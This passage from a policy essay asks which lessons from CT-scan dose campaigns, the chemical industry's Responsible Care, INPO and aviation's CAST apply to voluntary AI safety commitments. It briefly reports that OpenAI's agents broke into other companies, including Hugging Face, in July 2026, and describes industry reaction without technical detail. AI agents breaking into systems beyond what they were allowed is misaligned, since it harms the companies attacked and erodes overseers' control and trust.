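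Existing tests mostly look for dangerous abilities that developers hope not to find, as the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, explains in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. If a test finds nothing, the model may be safe or the test may be weak. Tests also go out of date. A pediatric CT protocol from 2008 would still suit a child today, but a test that challenged the models of 2024 may reveal little about those of 2026.

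Even a crude measure would be useful. The scanner dose index is a poor guide to a small child's dose, yet registries could use it to compare hospitals. AI companies could start with the number of days between the end of safety testing and a model's release. This would measure practice rather than harm, but every company could calculate it the same way.

AI's one clear advantage is that there are so few companies to persuade, though this also makes every holdout matter more. If 5 percent of hospitals ignore Image Gently, children at the other 95 percent still benefit. But if one of twelve AI companies releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, nobody may be protected by how careful the other eleven were. A hospital that finds its doses too high can also lower them for the next child, while a company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

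### When the toolmaker is also the user

Scanner manufacturers and hospitals are separate organizations, and each can make up for some of the other's failings. A manufacturer can install children's settings at a hospital whose staff have never heard of Image Gently. A hospital can measure its own doses and buy its next scanner from another manufacturer.

A frontier AI company usually builds the model, runs it for customers, sets its default behavior and keeps the records. This lets a careful company act fast, since a new default can reach all its users within a day, whereas hospitals had to upgrade or replace their CT scanners one by one. But nobody outside the company can give it a safer default for deciding when to release a model, and customers see only the finished product.

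Openly released models are more like CT scanners, because one organization builds the model and thousands of others choose how to run it. This is one reason the Hugging Face evidence on safe file formats resembles the CT evidence. It is also a reason not to expect similar results for decisions made inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

Developers also have less professional authority to resist an employer. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes to change this with a "Hippocratic Oath for AI" that would give developers professional duties like those of surgeons (Engineering Matters podcast, *What Can AI Engineers Learn From Medical Professionals?*).

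Requiring a licensed engineer's signature for a release would make it harder to overrule an engineer who refused to sign. But radiologists were already licensed when many hospitals scanned children on adult settings. Licensing lets a profession enforce a norm once its members agree on one, and AI developers do not yet agree on which tests a model must pass.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

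Chemical companies resemble AI companies more than hospitals do, because they compete with one another and their mistakes can hurt outsiders. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

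The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could decide by how much. They assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association expelled nobody for poor performance in the program's first decade.

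King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program's members cut pollution faster than other companies. US factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so figures were available from before and after the program began. The study covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

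The researchers weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. In 1990, companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Membership may have appealed to them because it made them look like everyone else.

Members then improved no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. Members also fell behind similar companies, but this result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so that comparison had few changes in membership to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

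Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so someone looking only at members could easily have credited the program with their share of the decline.

King and Lenox suggest that the companies were protecting a shared reputation more than shared air and water. An association can improve its industry's reputation by changing what people think, without reducing pollution. AI companies face the same temptation, since a joint code may calm the public whether or not anyone tests more carefully.

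#### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But companies with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, so the raw rates don't show the program's effect.

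To get around this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked for something that made companies join but had no direct effect on accidents. Some companies already had a legal duty to cut hazardous air pollution, so the program's promise to reduce pollution cost them little extra. They estimated that members had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year with the program and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 69 percent.

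The size of that effect is doubtful. The result is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and it depends on the assumption that the pollution rules did not affect safety. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods point to fewer accidents, but neither research team found that members cut pollution faster.

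Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to who pays and who benefits. Preventing accidents depends largely on managers' attention, and it saves the company money on insurance and lawsuits. Reducing pollution often means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbors. The same companies had promised both, so differences in how responsible they were can't easily explain why one promise worked better.

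#### Outside certification

In 2005 Responsible Care began to require certification by outside auditors, which should have made it harder for companies to join without meeting its requirements. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on average (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

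These results suggest that audits alone may not fix voluntary AI commitments. King looks back on this research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and lists outside checks as one feature of successful programs, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Certification may have done little because these auditors mostly examine management procedures, and a company can have excellent procedures and high emissions. AI auditors would learn more from checking which tests failed and what the company did next.

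### What stood behind voluntary schemes in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power and aviation are more encouraging examples. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that industry groups were key to making both safer, and that similar groups could use AI companies' expertise without burdening them too much. They draw four lessons from each industry. Five of their seven recommendations are for AI industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. The other two are for national regulators, so even supporters of voluntary schemes do not expect the industry to manage alone.

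#### Nuclear power

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its staff visit plants, monitor their data and tell operators about problems found elsewhere. Joining is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes how chief executives have to explain their results to one another.

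This peer pressure is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox also mention that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a careful operator had less reason to fear losing business to a careless one.

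Insurers add to the pressure. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Operators also jointly own an insurance company that can demand large extra premiums from all of them if its losses are high (InsuranceNewsNet, *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*). An accident at one plant can therefore cost the others money directly, besides turning the public against nuclear power.

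Safety also pays for itself to some extent. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A 1998 MIT study modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. The number of accidents INPO prevented is harder to estimate, because every operator joined and the NRC was tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island.

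INPO is now struggling to recruit newcomers. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Oklo said it hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework for small reactors. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, so they have not seen INPO save anyone money. The NRC's chair has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections, which could weaken the regulatory threat that helped INPO succeed.

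#### Aviation

Since the late 1990s, US airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and the government have met in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to study safety data and agree on improvements. Millam (2016), in *Big Brother vs. Safety*, credits CAST with leading many voluntary changes. The risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, although new aircraft and regulations also contributed.

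Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a similar group for AI, whose developers mostly work on safety separately and react to mistakes after they happen. But when airlines started cooperating, the government already investigated crashes and could ground aircraft, and airlines already had to report certain incidents. Incident reporting was not yet widespread in AI when *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviewed it.

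Reports also depend on staff who feel safe making them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey of crew members at Transocean, which operated the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Weeks before the rig's well blew out in 2010, 46 percent of those surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Morse writes in *BP Deepwater Horizon* that after the blowout, a national commission recommended that the oil industry create a body like INPO to supplement government regulation.

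#### How much of this backing AI has

AI companies do fear a shared disaster. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, staff at competing companies used Pacing the Frontier to ask the US government for tools to slow everyone down. The other supports are weak. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments give no institution the power to make a company change, delay or withdraw a model.

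In other fields, insurers can make advice almost as binding as law. State and local governments, for instance, usually adopt model building codes because insurers charge more where enforcement is lax. Insurers are not playing this role in AI. They have been pulling back from it, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and a company with no insurer doesn't have to meet an insurer's conditions.

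Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without anything as elaborate as INPO. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for cases that resembled AI and found only six worth studying. The two most successful were physicists' efforts in 1939–40 to keep nuclear research from Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. In the successful cases, the danger was easy to see, the field was small, and journals and famous scientists supported the effort. Governments usually made the rules mandatory later.

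Six cases, several of them from biology, can't establish what causes success, as Loke acknowledges. Still, the companies building the most advanced AI are few, and the July break-in made one danger easier to see. Journals have little influence over these companies, which can sell a model without publishing a paper on it. Large customers might have more. Loke notes that drug companies pressed DNA suppliers to screen orders, and a bank or government department could similarly refuse to buy a model until it had seen the safety test results.

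### Which AI practices a campaign could spread

The chemical industry's record suggests sorting AI practices by their cost to a company and the share of the benefit the company keeps. The last column is a judgment based on the precedents, since nobody has tested most of these practices in AI.

| Practice | Cost to the company | Who benefits | Closest precedent | What it probably takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
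| Safe file formats and automatic documentation | Almost nothing | Users and the company | Children's scanner settings | A campaign and a changed default |
| Looking for security holes in its own product | Moderate | Mostly its customers | Preventing chemical accidents | A campaign that gets managers' attention |
| Sharing near misses | Embarrassment and legal risk | All companies and the public | INPO and CAST | A trusted organization with a regulator behind it |
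| Testing for dangerous abilities | Staff, computing power and time | Mostly outsiders | Partly accidents, partly pollution | Common tests and outside checks of the results |
| Delaying a release | Sales and a lead over rivals | Mostly outsiders | Cutting chemical pollution | A rule or agreement that binds rivals |

A Hugging Face researcher needed about 40 minutes to write a good model card. Delaying a release is a much larger sacrifice. If a new model would bring in $6 billion a year, a month's delay would postpone $500 million of sales, and the company could lose some of those sales to rivals. Professional pride may be enough to get someone to write a model card, but it is unlikely to be enough to get a company to delay a release.

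Companies' behavior so far fits this ranking. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published new or updated safety frameworks around an international AI summit in early 2025. The documents spread quickly, but within 18 months four leading companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

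A voluntary campaign can fail even when taking part requires little money or effort. Many hospitals turned down free advice on kidney stone scans, and most model cards in 2022 did not describe the model's limitations.

#### Can an expensive practice become a norm?

One objection is that this sorting assumes a norm's advantages and drawbacks stay fixed. INPO's inspections are intrusive and expensive, yet every nuclear utility accepts them, because Three Mile Island convinced the operators that another operator's carelessness could ruin them. A serious AI accident could convince AI companies of the same thing. A company might then see a delay as protection for its own business, and developers who had already agreed on a norm would be ready to put it into practice.

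This is a good objection, and it has some support, since Amodei cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for changing his mind. But the step he committed Anthropic to take alone was admitting outside evaluators, a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model. Nuclear operators also had a regulator that could close their plants, and they were not racing one another to build a better reactor. A frightened AI company that has no such regulator and is racing its competitors may still decide that it is safer to stay ahead.

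The objection does show that a campaign can try to reduce the burden of a practice instead of asking companies to accept it. If safety tests take six weeks and a team starts them two weeks before the planned release, finishing them delays the release by four weeks. Starting six weeks before avoids that delay. The model may change during those weeks, so the team would have to repeat some tests on the final version. But developers often have a say in when testing starts, even at companies where only the chief executive can postpone a release.
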